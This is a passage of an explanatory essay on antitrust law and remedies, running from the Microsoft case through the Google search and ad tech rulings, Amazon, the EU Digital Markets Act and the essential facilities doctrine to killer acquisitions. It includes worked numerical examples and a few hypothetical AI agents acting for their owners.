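In June 2000 Jackson had ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one with Windows and the other with everything else, including Office and Internet Explorer. The appeals court vacated the order because he had not adequately explained his choice and had held no hearing on the disputed facts, although Microsoft had offered 23 witnesses. The court had also thrown out some of the findings the order rested on. The judges found no actual bias, but they sent the case to a different judge because Jackson had given secret interviews to reporters during the case.

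The government then dropped the break-up and the tying claim, and submitted a settlement in November 2001. A new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, approved its main terms a year later. The settlement let PC makers install and promote rival browsers and other middleware, and hide Microsoft's icons. Microsoft could not retaliate against them and had to offer the twenty largest the same licence terms. It also had to disclose the Windows routines that its own middleware used, and license the protocols that let Windows PCs communicate with its servers.

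The decree let Microsoft leave the browser's code inside Windows. Massachusetts appealed, objecting to this and to terms on Java and disclosure that it considered weak, but the appeals court upheld the decree in 2004. Parts of the decree stayed in force until 2011.

### What the European Union added

The European case began with a complaint from Sun and concerned different products. In March 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had used its position in PCs to become dominant in work group servers, the computers that handle shared files and printing in an office. Microsoft had withheld information that rival servers needed to work properly with Windows. The Commission also found that including Windows Media Player with Windows had weakened competition among media players.

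The European Commission fined Microsoft €497.2 million and gave it 120 days to disclose the server information. Microsoft also had to offer a version of Windows without Media Player, but it charged the same price for that version and few people wanted it. The order on servers was more useful, though Microsoft resisted it for years and paid further fines. The decision dealt with the spread of a monopoly into neighbouring markets. The American case had failed on this point because the government did not define a browser market.

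### Too late for Netscape, but perhaps not for Google

The dates support the view that the legal remedy came too late for Netscape. Microsoft began the conduct at issue in 1995, but the appeals court didn't rule until 2001 and the final decree came in 2002. AOL had bought Netscape in 1999, and by 2002 Internet Explorer accounted for more than 90% of browser use. The appeals court said that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry", although it thought three years from complaint to appeal was quick for a case of this size.

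The government had already accused Microsoft in October 1997 of breaking the 1994 settlement by bundling its browser with Windows 95, and a judge ordered a temporary halt that December. The appeals court reversed the order in June 1998 because the settlement, which was meant mainly to stop licensing abuses, did not forbid that kind of bundling.

Earlier action might not have saved Netscape, however. Internet Explorer had become a good browser by 1997, and Netscape then went more than three years without releasing a full new version of Navigator. Microsoft also gave Internet Explorer away, which the appeals court held was lawful. This probably did great damage to Netscape, which had been charging for Navigator, but it also benefited users. The journalist Chalmers reported Jackson's view that the competition had improved Navigator and lowered the cost of browsers.

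On the more favourable view, the case restrained Microsoft enough for later firms, above all Google, to grow. Google reached most of its early users through Internet Explorer, and without the decree Microsoft could have pressed PC makers to keep its software off their machines, as it had done with Navigator. Instead, Dell agreed in 2006 to install Google's software on its PCs. A year later Google complained that Windows Vista favoured Microsoft's tool for searching a computer's files, and Microsoft agreed under the decree to change Vista.

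These examples concern software on PCs, while Google's main product was a website that users could visit without installing anything. The decree did not require Microsoft to treat search engines equally, and it had little effect on phones, where Apple and Google later succeeded and Microsoft failed. The case probably made Microsoft more cautious, but there is much stronger evidence that this protection came too late for Netscape than that Google needed it.

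## Google and Amazon: default payments, data and seller terms

Google may owe some of its early growth to the decree that restrained Microsoft. It first won users with better results. Even Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs against the company, writes in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026) that it "captured the search market by making a superior tool". Google later protected its position with contracts much like Microsoft's, but paid for them mainly in cash. These contracts made it the **default** search engine, the one a phone or browser uses unless its owner picks another.

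### How one default pays for the next

Google records which results people click and uses that data to rank results for later searches. Better results attract more users, who in turn attract advertisers. Google uses the advertising revenue to pay for more default placements, which bring in more searches.

Google paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to the phone makers, carriers and browser companies that send it searches, according to the *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Apple alone received about $20 billion in 2022. Half of all American searches went through the defaults set under these contracts, and another 20% went through copies of Chrome, Google's browser, that users had installed themselves. Google's share of searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020 and was nearly 95% on phones. Phone makers and carriers earned a higher share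 of revenue if they made Google the only search engine on a device, and nearly all the devices under such contracts were in the top payment tier.

Google would win most defaults even without exclusive terms. Suppose the owners of one phone model make 100 million searches a year. Sixty million go to whichever engine is the default, and the rest go to Google either way. If Google earns 5 cents a search and a rival earns 3, the default is worth $3 million to Google and $1.8 million to the rival. Google can outbid the rival by paying slightly more than $1.8 million and still gain almost $1.2 million. The engine that earns more per search wins every auction like this, and Google earns more partly because it already has most of the searches.

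### The 2024 ruling and the 2025 remedy

The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken section 2 of the Sherman Act by using exclusive contracts to maintain its monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown with the results. The contracts kept rivals from getting the search queries they needed to improve.

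A small search engine could lawfully sign the same default-search contracts as Google. Google began sharing revenue with Apple in 2005, and Congress has not banned the practice since, but Google's market share grew until the contracts shut out too much competition to be lawful. An AI agent that renewed such a contract every year would have to notice when its owner had grown too large to sign it lawfully.

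Mehta decided on the remedy in September 2025.

| What the government asked for | Decision | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sale of Chrome | Refused | Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints. |
| Possible later sale of the Android phone system | Refused | The same, and nobody had shown that a sale was feasible. |
| Ban on exclusive contracts | Ordered | Phone makers and browsers need to be free to deal with rivals. |
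| Ban on paying for defaults | Refused for now | It could hurt phone makers, browser companies and consumers. |
| Sharing of search data | Ordered in part | Google gained much of its data advantage through the illegal contracts. |
| Supply of Google's results and ads to rivals | Ordered, mostly on ordinary commercial terms | Rivals can use them while they build their own systems. |
| Screens that ask users to choose an engine | Refused | There was little evidence that they help. |

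Google must share parts of its index of web pages and some data on what users do, but not its advertising data. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v Google Search Case*, it must share them at marginal cost (what it costs Google to supply the data). The remedy lasts six years. Google had asked for three and the government for up to ten.

Mehta accepted that the payments discourage change but thought a ban might backfire. Apple and others would probably keep Google as the default anyway, since their customers prefer it, and Google would save tens of billions of dollars. If they switched, many users would go back to Google, and the new engine would pay less because it wouldn't have to outbid anyone. Mozilla feared that losing the money could put its Firefox browser out of business. The government's economist predicted that a ban could move 31% of searches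 to competitors, but Mehta found her assumptions unrealistic.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* and other critiques argue that the remedy still allows the conduct at the centre of the case. The auction example supports this view, because Google can no longer tie its payments to a placement of more than a year but can still outbid a weaker search engine every year. Mehta answered that AI companies now have enough money to bid against Google. That may be true of a few very rich ones, but it does little to help an ordinary search engine. Mehta also said he would reconsider a payment ban if competition did not recover.

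Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it competed on the merits (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The federal government wants the appeals court to uphold the ruling against Google but reverse the decision on payments. The states say that Google would otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), so the case will be more than six years old before an appeals court rules.

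### What the remedy does about AI assistants

No witness at the original 2023 trial described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedy hearing did. Apple executive Eddy Cue also testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots.

The District Court therefore extended the remedy to AI. Google may not sign exclusive contracts for its Gemini assistant, or require phone makers that want its app store to install Gemini. Competing AI companies can also get Google's search data and results if they meet security standards and plan to compete "in or with" the search market. Mehta added "or with" to make clear that companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could qualify.

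Google objected that chatbots were not part of the market it had monopolized. Mehta included them anyway, relying on the Microsoft decree, which had covered server software because it was the newest threat to Windows, even though the case was about browsers and Java. Including chatbots is probably the most useful part of his remedy, because his order took effect while companies were still competing over AI assistants, whereas the Microsoft decree came after Netscape had lost.

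### Google's advertising exchange

When someone opens a news site, software sells the advertising space on the page in a fraction of a second. The publisher offers the space through an **ad server**, advertisers bid through buying tools, and an **ad exchange** runs the auction. Google owned a leading product at all three stages. It acquired the ad server by buying DoubleClick in 2008, after the FTC had cleared the deal.

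In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, ruled that Google had broken the law by monopolizing the markets for ad servers and ad exchanges and by tying its products in those markets together. Publishers could get live bids from Google's exchange only if they used its ad server. She rejected another claim, about the tools advertisers use to buy ads.

Google also designed auction rules that favoured its own exchange. Montoya (2026) describes two, "First Look" and "Last Look", in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*. First Look let Google's exchange bid before the others, and it had to beat only an estimate of their bids, usually based on past averages. Suppose a rival exchange has paid $2 on average for a thousand views but would pay $5 for this audience. Google's exchange could take the space for just over $2 before the rival could bid. Last Look let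 Google's exchange see the best competing offer before bidding. If that offer was $2, an advertiser willing to pay $4 could win with $2.01. In both cases, the publisher earned less than it would have in a fair auction.

The government asked Brinkema to make Google sell the exchange and publish the ad server's auction logic. She refused both requests on 2 September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). Instead, she imposed rules of conduct meant to stop Google from favouring its own services. The Justice Department has not ruled out an appeal.

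The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in 2025 for the same conduct. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission thinks only a sale of part of the business would fix the problem. The Bell System's history supports this view, since the break-up worked better than decades of FCC supervision. Google's auctions happen too fast for anyone to supervise them one at a time, and Google understands its software better than any monitor will.

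### Amazon and prices on other websites

The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, accusing it of illegally maintaining monopolies in online retail and in services for the independent sellers on its website. One of their main claims is that Amazon punishes sellers who charge less elsewhere, by burying their listings or removing the button that lets shoppers buy from them with one click.

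Suppose a seller needs $12 from each item after fees. If Amazon's fees take 40% of the price, the seller has to charge $20 there. A competing website that takes 20% could offer the same item for $15. But a seller who depends on Amazon for most of its sales can't risk a penalty for charging less elsewhere, so it charges $20 on both sites, and the competing website gains no customers from its lower fees. In general, a seller who needs k dollars and pays a fraction f in fees must charge k/(1 − f). If Amazon raised its fees to 50%, the seller would have to charge $24 on Amazon and would charge the same on the competing website.

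The FTC's other main claim is that Amazon in effect requires sellers to use its warehouses and delivery service if they want their products to qualify for Prime, its membership programme with fast delivery. Sellers badly want to qualify because Prime members are among Amazon's best customers. As a result of the requirement, competing warehouse companies lose the business they need to become efficient, and sellers find it more expensive to sell on several websites at once.

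Amazon answers that a shop shouldn't have to promote a bad price, and that its delivery service is optional and cheaper than the alternatives. It also says it offers the lowest prices every day, although it was responding to a separate suit over its advertising auctions (Amazon, 2026). Even if that is true, Amazon could still have broken the law. If sellers raise their prices on other sites to avoid a penalty, Amazon will match or beat every competitor's prices while shoppers pay more on every site.

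No court has yet decided the main case. The trial is due to start in late March 2027, but Amazon and the FTC disagree about whether to delay it, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (Knox, 2026) reports that some sellers complain Amazon's fees and policies have become worse since the FTC sued.

### Can anyone corner data?

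Unlike a seller of oil, an owner of training data can sell the same material to many AI companies. Most of the well-known licences are not exclusive, since the owner usually earns more that way. The discussion site Reddit told investors in February 2024 that it had signed data licences worth $203 million in total. Reuters reported that Google was paying it about $60 million a year, and OpenAI signed a deal with Reddit that May. OpenAI also licensed articles from News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, in a deal the newspaper said could be worth more than $250 million over five years.

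An owner can still make data scarcer by cutting off free access. In 2024 Reddit blocked search engines that would not accept its terms, and for a while Google was the only major one that showed new Reddit posts. Reddit said this had nothing to do with its Google contract. Licences also raise costs for start-ups, which may not be able to afford several. But owning data gives less control than owning a pipeline, because once someone has copied an article, its owner can only sue. In 2025 Reddit sued the AI company Anthropic for allegedly taking its users' posts without a licence.

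Google's records of what people search for and click on are much easier to protect than published articles. Only Google sees them, and they go out of date, so a rival that stole last year's records would have no data on this week's news. Whoever owns the service that generates such data controls its supply, much as Standard Oil controlled oil through its pipelines.

How much this helps depends on how rare the search is. Suppose a search engine estimates what share of people click a certain result, and the true share is half. With n past searches, the typical error is 0.5/√n. The table compares a leader that has handled 9 billion searches with a rival that has handled 1 billion.

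| How often people make the search | Leader's examples | Leader's typical error | Rival's examples | Rival's typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Once in 100,000 searches | 90,000 | 0.2 points | 10,000 | 0.5 points |
| Once in 10 million | 900 | 1.7 points | 100 | 5 points |
| Once in a billion | 9 | 17 points | 1 | 50 points |

For common searches, both engines know enough. For rare ones, the leader has a rough idea and the rival is guessing.

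Experiments by Tobias Klein and colleagues show the same pattern. With enough data, a small search engine's results were about as good as Google's, and the overall gap in quality came from less popular searches. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found little evidence that search engines became less accurate when they kept records for less time, which suggests that old data adds little.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Google users to try Microsoft's Bing for two weeks, and 33% of those who accepted wanted to keep using it afterwards. They also estimated from Microsoft's search records that giving Bing Google's data would improve Bing's results only slightly. More data seems to help the leader, but habit and defaults probably protect Google more, so the order to share data may achieve less than a ban on default payments would have.

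### Rules before a monopoly case

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA), passed in 2022, sets duties in advance for the largest platforms. It covers companies that run services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that have annual EU sales of €7.5 billion or a market value of €75 billion. To enforce these duties, the European Commission doesn't have to define a market or prove that a practice harmed competition. Covered platforms must let sellers charge less elsewhere, so the practice at issue in Amazon's American trial has been banned in the EU since the duties took effect in March 2024.

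The DMA also bans platforms from favouring their own services in rankings, and requires Google to share search data on fair terms. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to give competitors that data and to open Android to other companies' AI services. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that competing search engines and AI chatbots will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost. Google had wanted to remove more than 90% of the distinct searches from the data. Rare searches raise a real privacy concern because they can reveal who typed them, but they are also the searches competitors most need.

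A week later the Commission fined Google €890 million, the company's first penalty under the DMA, for favouring its own services in search results and restricting developers in its app store (Stanciuc (2026), in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). The search part was €460 million, or 0.13% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet; the law allows up to 10%. The search breach had lasted 28 months, and the decision doesn't cover the AI summaries Google now shows above its results (Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*). The Commission has also threatened daily fines if Google doesn't comply.

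The DMA has been faster than ordinary competition law. The Commission began investigating Google for favouring its own shopping service in 2010, fined it in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. Under the DMA, the Commission reached a similar decision 28 months after the duty took effect. But the DMA has so far barely changed which search engine Europeans use, and Google still had about 90% of the market in 2025.

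## When a monopolist must share: the essential facilities doctrine

The European Union requires Google by statute to share search data, and an American judge ordered Google to share some after finding that it had broken the law. Without such a statute or finding, a competitor that needs something a monopolist owns is in a much weaker position in the United States. A U.S. Department of Justice report explains that firms, including monopolists in most cases, can generally choose whom they deal with, a right the Supreme Court recognised in 1919. The main exception is for an **essential facility**, which competitors need and cannot reasonably duplicate, and to which a court may order access. Judges developed this exception over about seventy years, but the Supreme Court has since come close to abandoning it.

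### The crossings at St. Louis

In the early twentieth century, 24 railways met at St. Louis, but none ran through it. About half ended on the Illinois side of the Mississippi and the rest on the Missouri side. Freight could cross by the Eads Bridge, the Merchants' Bridge or a ferry that carried railway cars. No railway could afford to build another bridge alone.

In 1889 the financier Jay Gould and several railways agreed to form the Terminal Railroad Association, which bought the Eads bridge at St. Louis and the lines connected to it. Congress had authorised another bridge, the Merchants' Bridge, on condition that no shareholder in another bridge company could own its stock. Congress later dropped the condition, and the association soon controlled that bridge too. When the Rock Island railway tried to buy the ferry company to get its own route into St. Louis, the association's owners bid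 against it, then ended the contest by making the Rock Island a co-owner of the association. Fourteen railways eventually controlled every crossing. Other railways could use the crossings for the same charges, but any of the fourteen could veto a new owner.

The government asked for a break-up. In its 1912 opinion (available on FindLaw), the Supreme Court found the arrangement illegal but accepted that a single system suited the city's geography. It ordered the owners to admit any railway to joint ownership on fair terms, and to let railways that did not join use the crossings on nearly equal terms. The lower court would separate the three systems only if the parties could not agree on such a plan.

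*Associated Press v. United States* (1945) applied similar reasoning to a news agency owned by more than 1,200 newspapers. Its by-laws barred members from selling news to outsiders and helped them keep local competitors from joining. The Court held the by-laws unlawful. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applied in both cases because competitors had agreed to control the facility together.

### A power company that would not carry power

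Otter Tail Power sold electricity to homes and businesses in 465 of the 510 towns in its part of Minnesota and the Dakotas, under franchises that lasted 10 to 20 years. When the franchises expired in Elbow Lake, Minnesota, and Hankinson, North Dakota, the residents voted to run their own systems. Other suppliers were willing to sell them power, but only Otter Tail had the lines to deliver it. Acting alone, Otter Tail refused to carry the power or to sell the towns any of its own at wholesale. Elbow Lake built a generating plant and got the Federal Power Commission to order a connection to Otter Tail's lines. Hankinson gave up and renewed the franchise.

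In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held, four to three, that these refusals were illegal monopolization. The Federal Power Commission had asked the Court to rule for Otter Tail. Justice Stewart, dissenting, argued that Congress had declined to make utilities carry power for everyone and had left such decisions to the commission.

### The four elements

According to Project DISCO, a federal appeals court first named the essential facilities doctrine in 1977. The best-known test comes from the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983), the suit over Bell's local lines. A plaintiff must show four things:

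1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denied the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly have provided it.

Duplicating Bell's local network would have taken millions of miles of cable, and regulators would not have approved such a wasteful project. AT&T also had trouble arguing that connections were impractical, because it had made some under a court order and dismantled them as soon as a higher court lifted the order.

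### The Aspen ski ticket

The Supreme Court took a different approach two years later. Aspen Skiing Company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. The mountains' owners had sold a joint six-day ticket in most seasons since 1962 and usually divided the revenue according to where people skied. For the 1978-79 season, Aspen Skiing offered Highlands a fixed 12.5% of the revenue, well below its historical average. An Aspen Skiing director told Highlands he had advocated making an offer that Highlands could not accept.

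After the joint ticket ended, Highlands tried to buy Aspen Skiing's daily tickets at full retail price to include in its own package, but an Aspen Skiing official answered, "we will not support our competition". Highlands' share of the market fell from 20.5% to 11% in four years. A jury awarded Highlands $2.5 million, which the court tripled.

The Supreme Court upheld the award in 1985 without relying on the essential facilities doctrine (opinion on FindLaw). The Court considered it enough that Aspen Skiing had turned down profitable sales and annoyed its own customers without any efficiency reason. If a ticket sells for p and serving one more skier costs c, each refused sale costs the monopolist p − c. A firm would accept that loss only if it expected to gain more from weakening its competitor. The reasoning is less convincing if the skier would have bought a ticket directly from Aspen Skiing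 anyway, because Aspen Skiing then loses nothing by refusing to sell to Highlands.

### Areeda, *Trinko* and *linkLine*

In 1989 the antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda published an influential attack on the doctrine, calling it "an epithet in need of limiting principles". He thought courts should order sharing only in exceptional cases, where it would probably lower prices or increase output, and only on terms they could explain and supervise.

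The Supreme Court drew heavily on Areeda in *Verizon Communications, Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established local telephone companies to let competitors use their networks. In late 1999 Verizon, the main local company in New York, left many competitors' orders unfilled, and regulators penalized it. A law firm that bought local service from AT&T, by then one of those competitors, sued Verizon for monopolization.

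All nine justices ruled for Verizon, although three did not join Justice Scalia's opinion. He wrote that *Aspen* was "at or near the outer boundary" of liability under section 2. Aspen Skiing had ended a voluntary arrangement and refused to sell its competitor something it sold to the public. Verizon had dealt with competitors only because the law required it, and it did not sell the public the parts of its network they wanted. Scalia also saw little need for antitrust courts to intervene where regulators were already acting. In *Otter Tail*, by contrast, the commission's powers had not protected the company from antitrust liability.

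In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court neither accepted nor rejected the essential facilities doctrine, as Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Trinko Decision* explains. Scalia wrote only that the doctrine has no use where a statute already provides access.

*Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009) dealt with the price of access. Suppose a monopolist charges a competing internet provider $30 a month for a line and sells its own service to households for $32. If the competitor has $5 of other costs, it loses $3 a month on each customer if it matches that price. The Supreme Court held that this is lawful if the monopolist has no antitrust duty to sell the line and its retail price is not predatory, according to Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Pacific Bell Telephone Co. v. linkLine Communications, Inc*. A monopolist can therefore keep a competitor out without refusing to sell,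 by charging a price the competitor cannot afford.

The Court also refused to combine a failed claim about the wholesale price with a failed claim about the retail price. Law360's *Duke Energy Settlement Raises Key Antitrust Questions* (2026) interprets this to mean that courts must decide whether each act was unlawful by itself. That is hard to reconcile with *Grinnell*, where the Court considered the alarm companies' conduct together. If courts adopt the Law360 reading, an AI agent's plan could be lawful as a whole as long as each step was lawful.

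### Investment, prices and collusion

*Trinko* gives three reasons for caution about forced sharing, in a passage that Truth on the Market's *Justice Scalia, Monopolization, and Economic Efficiency* (2016) quotes. The first is that it may discourage investment. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a data centre that has an even chance of success and will earn $240 million if it succeeds and the company doesn't have to share it. The expected earnings are $120 million, so the company builds. If a court would make it share for a fee that cuts its earnings from a successful data centre to $180 million, the expected earnings fall to $90 million and it doesn't build. A judge who saw only the successful data centre might think $180 million was generous because they overlooked the risk of failure.

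This argument is weaker when the monopolist bought facilities that already existed, as the St. Louis railways did. An AI agent that buys up existing data centres hasn't added any compute. But the argument still has some force, because some builders may invest partly in the hope of selling to such a buyer.

Scalia also warned that courts would have to act as "central planners" and set prices. The St. Louis order avoided much of this work by giving outsiders nearly the same terms as the owners, and in *Aspen* the court could use the retail price as a benchmark. A judge has far less basis for setting a price when the owner has never let anyone else use the facility.

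His last concern was that competitors forced to negotiate might also fix prices. The Aspen record gives this some support. In 1975 Colorado's attorney general sued both ski companies, alleging that they had used their talks about the joint ticket to fix prices. The settlement let them keep the ticket if each set its own prices before the talks began, so the risk was manageable.

Scholars disagree about how much of the doctrine is left. Guggenberger (2021), in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy*, attributes many of the objections to myths and wants courts to apply the doctrine to online platforms. Gavil thinks *Trinko* departed from earlier law and that judges can limit its reach. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) argues that the Court disparaged well-accepted antitrust doctrines and gave lower courts a minimal enforcement agenda. Nachbar (2023), in *Essential Facilities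 and the Law of the Hammer*, considers essential facilities a "doctrine" in name only. Nachbar's view is the better guide to what a plaintiff can expect today, because the Supreme Court has never decided a case on the doctrine by name.

### What a competitor can still rely on

A monopolist that ends a profitable arrangement with a competitor can still face liability under *Aspen*. Many courts treat this as the only exception to the right to refuse to deal with competitors. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, recently ruled for Apple in a dispute over data Apple had withheld, but seemed to recognise essential facilities as a second exception, according to Network Law Review.

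The *Aspen* exception perversely makes a monopolist legally safer if it never deals with competitors than if it deals with them and then stops. An AI agent told to minimise its owner's legal risk might therefore refuse to deal with competitors from the start.

Conditional refusals are easier to challenge. If a monopolist will sell only to customers who avoid its competitors, a court can examine that condition as an exclusive contract.

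Statutes and regulators provide the most dependable access. In 1996 the federal energy regulator ordered utilities to open their transmission lines to other sellers of power, which largely solved the problem in *Otter Tail* without requiring each town to sue.

### Europe, from newspaper delivery to Android Auto

European Union law also began with a strict test. In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice said refusing access would be unlawful only if the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the smaller publisher, had no objective justification, and concerned an indispensable service. The smaller publisher could not meet the test merely by showing that its circulation was too low to support a second network.

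In February 2025 the Court relaxed the test for some digital platforms. Google had refused to let JuicePass, an electric-car charging app from the energy company Enel, work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. Italy's competition authority fined Google €102 million in 2021, according to Reuters' *Google loses fight on Android Auto access, bodes ill for Big Tech* (2025). The Court ruled that such a refusal can be unlawful if access would make the app more attractive, even if the app can survive without the platform. It held that the stricter *Bronner* test did not apply because Google had created Android Auto for outside developers to use, according to Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025). A platform may even have to write new software to accommodate an app, for appropriate payment, unless it has security or technical grounds for refusing.

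Physical infrastructure still gets the stricter treatment. Houthoff's *Court of Justice clarifies applicability of essential facilities doctrine* (2026) describes the Court of Justice's late 2025 ruling on Lukoil's oil transport and storage facilities in Bulgaria. The Court said a dominant company has to share its infrastructure only in exceptional cases, even if it acquired it through privatisation rather than building it. That makes the objection about bought facilities less useful in Europe.

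### A refusal to rent compute

Imagine an AI agent has lawfully bought its owner 80,000 of the 100,000 AI chips in a region. The owner rents chips to banks and hospitals but has never rented any to another AI developer. A competing developer asks to rent 5,000 chips at the public price, and the agent refuses.

| Element | Bell's local lines | The region's compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control by a monopolist | Bell ran the local network. | The owner has 80% of the region's chips, but only 8% if the market is a wider area with a million chips in all. |
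| No reasonable way to duplicate | A second network made no economic sense. | New data centres are slow and expensive, but companies keep building them. |
| Denial | AT&T refused the connections. | The agent refused outright. |
| Feasibility | AT&T had already made some connections. | The owner may need the chips or have promised them to others. |

The claim would probably fail on the first two elements. Developers can train a model far from its users, so a court might well define a market larger than the region. If it accepted the regional market, it would ask whether the competitor could build its own data centre, and a two-year delay might not count as impossibility even if it ruined the competitor. The feasibility of sharing is also uncertain. The MCI court noted that limited space can justify a refusal, and chips rented to a competitor are unavailable to anyone else.

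A competitor that proved all four elements would still have to overcome *Trinko*, because the owner had never dealt with other developers. Its best argument would be that the agent refused to sell it something on sale to the public, as Aspen Skiing did. The case would be much stronger if the agent had cancelled an existing rental and left the chips idle. It would also be stronger if several owners had agreed to exclude the competitor, as in St. Louis.

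Even a good claim might take too long to win. MCI had been negotiating with AT&T for more than a year by November 1973, but the appeals court did not rule in MCI's favour until 1983.

In Europe, the competitor would cite *Android Auto*, because the owner already rents chips to outsiders. But adding one more app to a platform takes little from its other users, while renting out 5,000 chips leaves 5,000 fewer for everyone else, so a court could easily decide that *Bronner* is the closer precedent.

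### Proposals for AI infrastructure

Several recent proposals would impose duties on AI companies without relying on the American doctrine. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson and Celani (2026) discuss companies that sell inference (running a trained model to answer requests) and also own competing apps. Such a company could give its rivals slower service without openly refusing them. Besanson and Celani would require these companies to provide equal quality of service, disclose how they route requests and offer non-discriminatory terms, but only where evidence shows that they act as gatekeepers.

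A companion paper, also called *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), models when such discrimination would be profitable. Its figures for individual companies compare risks under stated assumptions, so they aren't evidence that any company is discriminating this way.

*Infrastructure Routing Control* (PYMNTS, 2026) goes further, arguing that regulators should act when a firm controls a layer of computing or energy infrastructure that rivals must use, whatever the firm's market share. This would let them act on a chokepoint earlier than section 2 does, but Congress would probably have to change the law first.

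In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, more cautiously suggested that intervention may be justified when agreements, such as exclusivity deals, could shut rivals out of compute. Existing law already allows challenges to such agreements, but a challenge would not help the developer in the example, because the agent bought the chips outright and refused to share them.

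## Buying rivals and hiring away their staff

A monopolist can buy its competitors instead of cutting them off from something they need. Standard Oil bought most of its rivals. Since 2024, large technology companies have also been hiring start-ups' best people and acquiring their technology without buying the companies, which can keep a deal out of merger review.

### Why the incumbent outbids everyone else

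Suppose a company would earn $100 million from a product if it were the only seller. If a start-up enters with a similar product, prices fall, and the company earns $40 million and the start-up $30 million. An outside buyer would pay at most $30 million for the start-up. The company would pay up to $60 million, because that is what it loses if the start-up competes.

Let M be the monopoly profit, and let I and E be the incumbent's and the entrant's profits when they compete. The incumbent can outbid an outsider if M − I is greater than E, that is, if M is greater than I + E. This is usually true when the products are similar. An owner of both products could charge the same prices as two competitors, so it can't earn less than their combined profits, and it normally earns more by charging higher prices.

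The incumbent may not want the product. Suppose the start-up still has to spend $10 million on development and has an even chance of success. Finishing the product is worth 0.5 × 30 − 10 = $5 million to the start-up, so it would continue. The incumbent would earn $110 million from selling both products, only $10 million more than from its own alone. Finishing the new one is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 10 = −$5 million to the incumbent, so it would stop the work. It would still pay up to 0.5 × 60 = $30 million for a start-up worth $5 million, and customers would get neither the new product nor the lower prices. Buying a young firm to end its competing product is called a **killer acquisition**.

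### Drug projects that stopped after a purchase

The drug company Questcor had a monopoly with Acthar, a hormone treatment for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. Questcor's parent company paid $100 million in 2017 to settle the FTC's case.

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, followed more than 16,000 drug projects at over 4,000 companies to find out how common such purchases are. They could see each project's milestones no matter who owned it. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same type of disease by the same mechanism. About 22.7% of acquired projects overlapped.

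After a purchase, an overlapping project had a 13.4% chance of reaching a development milestone in a given year, compared with 17.5% for other acquired projects. To estimate the number of killer acquisitions, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that buyers meant to kill a fraction n of the overlapping projects, which then had no chance of development, and developed the rest at the normal rate. Solving 13.4 = (1 − n) × 17.5 gives n = 23.4%. Overlapping projects made up 22.7% of acquisitions, so killer acquisitions made up 5.3%. If the normal rate is instead the 19.9% for projects that nobody bought, the share is 7.4%. These estimates correspond to 46 to 63 killer acquisitions a year.

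The overlapping projects had been progressing as well as the others before the purchase, so buyers were not just acquiring failing projects. Nor were they buying companies for their staff, since only 22% of the inventors moved to the buyer, and those who did filed 30% fewer patents afterwards. Development fell mostly where the buyer faced little competition. The best evidence of intent is that overlapping deals clustered just below the price at which a buyer must notify the government, while other deals did not.

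The percentages don't transfer easily to software or AI. Drug projects are separate and patented, and databases track them, so a researcher can see when one stops. A software company often builds a start-up's code into its own product and reassigns the engineers, and it may then close the start-up's app while still using everything it bought. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told MLex (2026) that AI companies are more likely to buy technology to improve their own products than to eliminate a rival. He said he would act if he saw documents showing that a buyer meant to remove a threat. An AI agent that logs its reasoning might leave more such documents than most executives do.

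### Instagram, WhatsApp and TikTok

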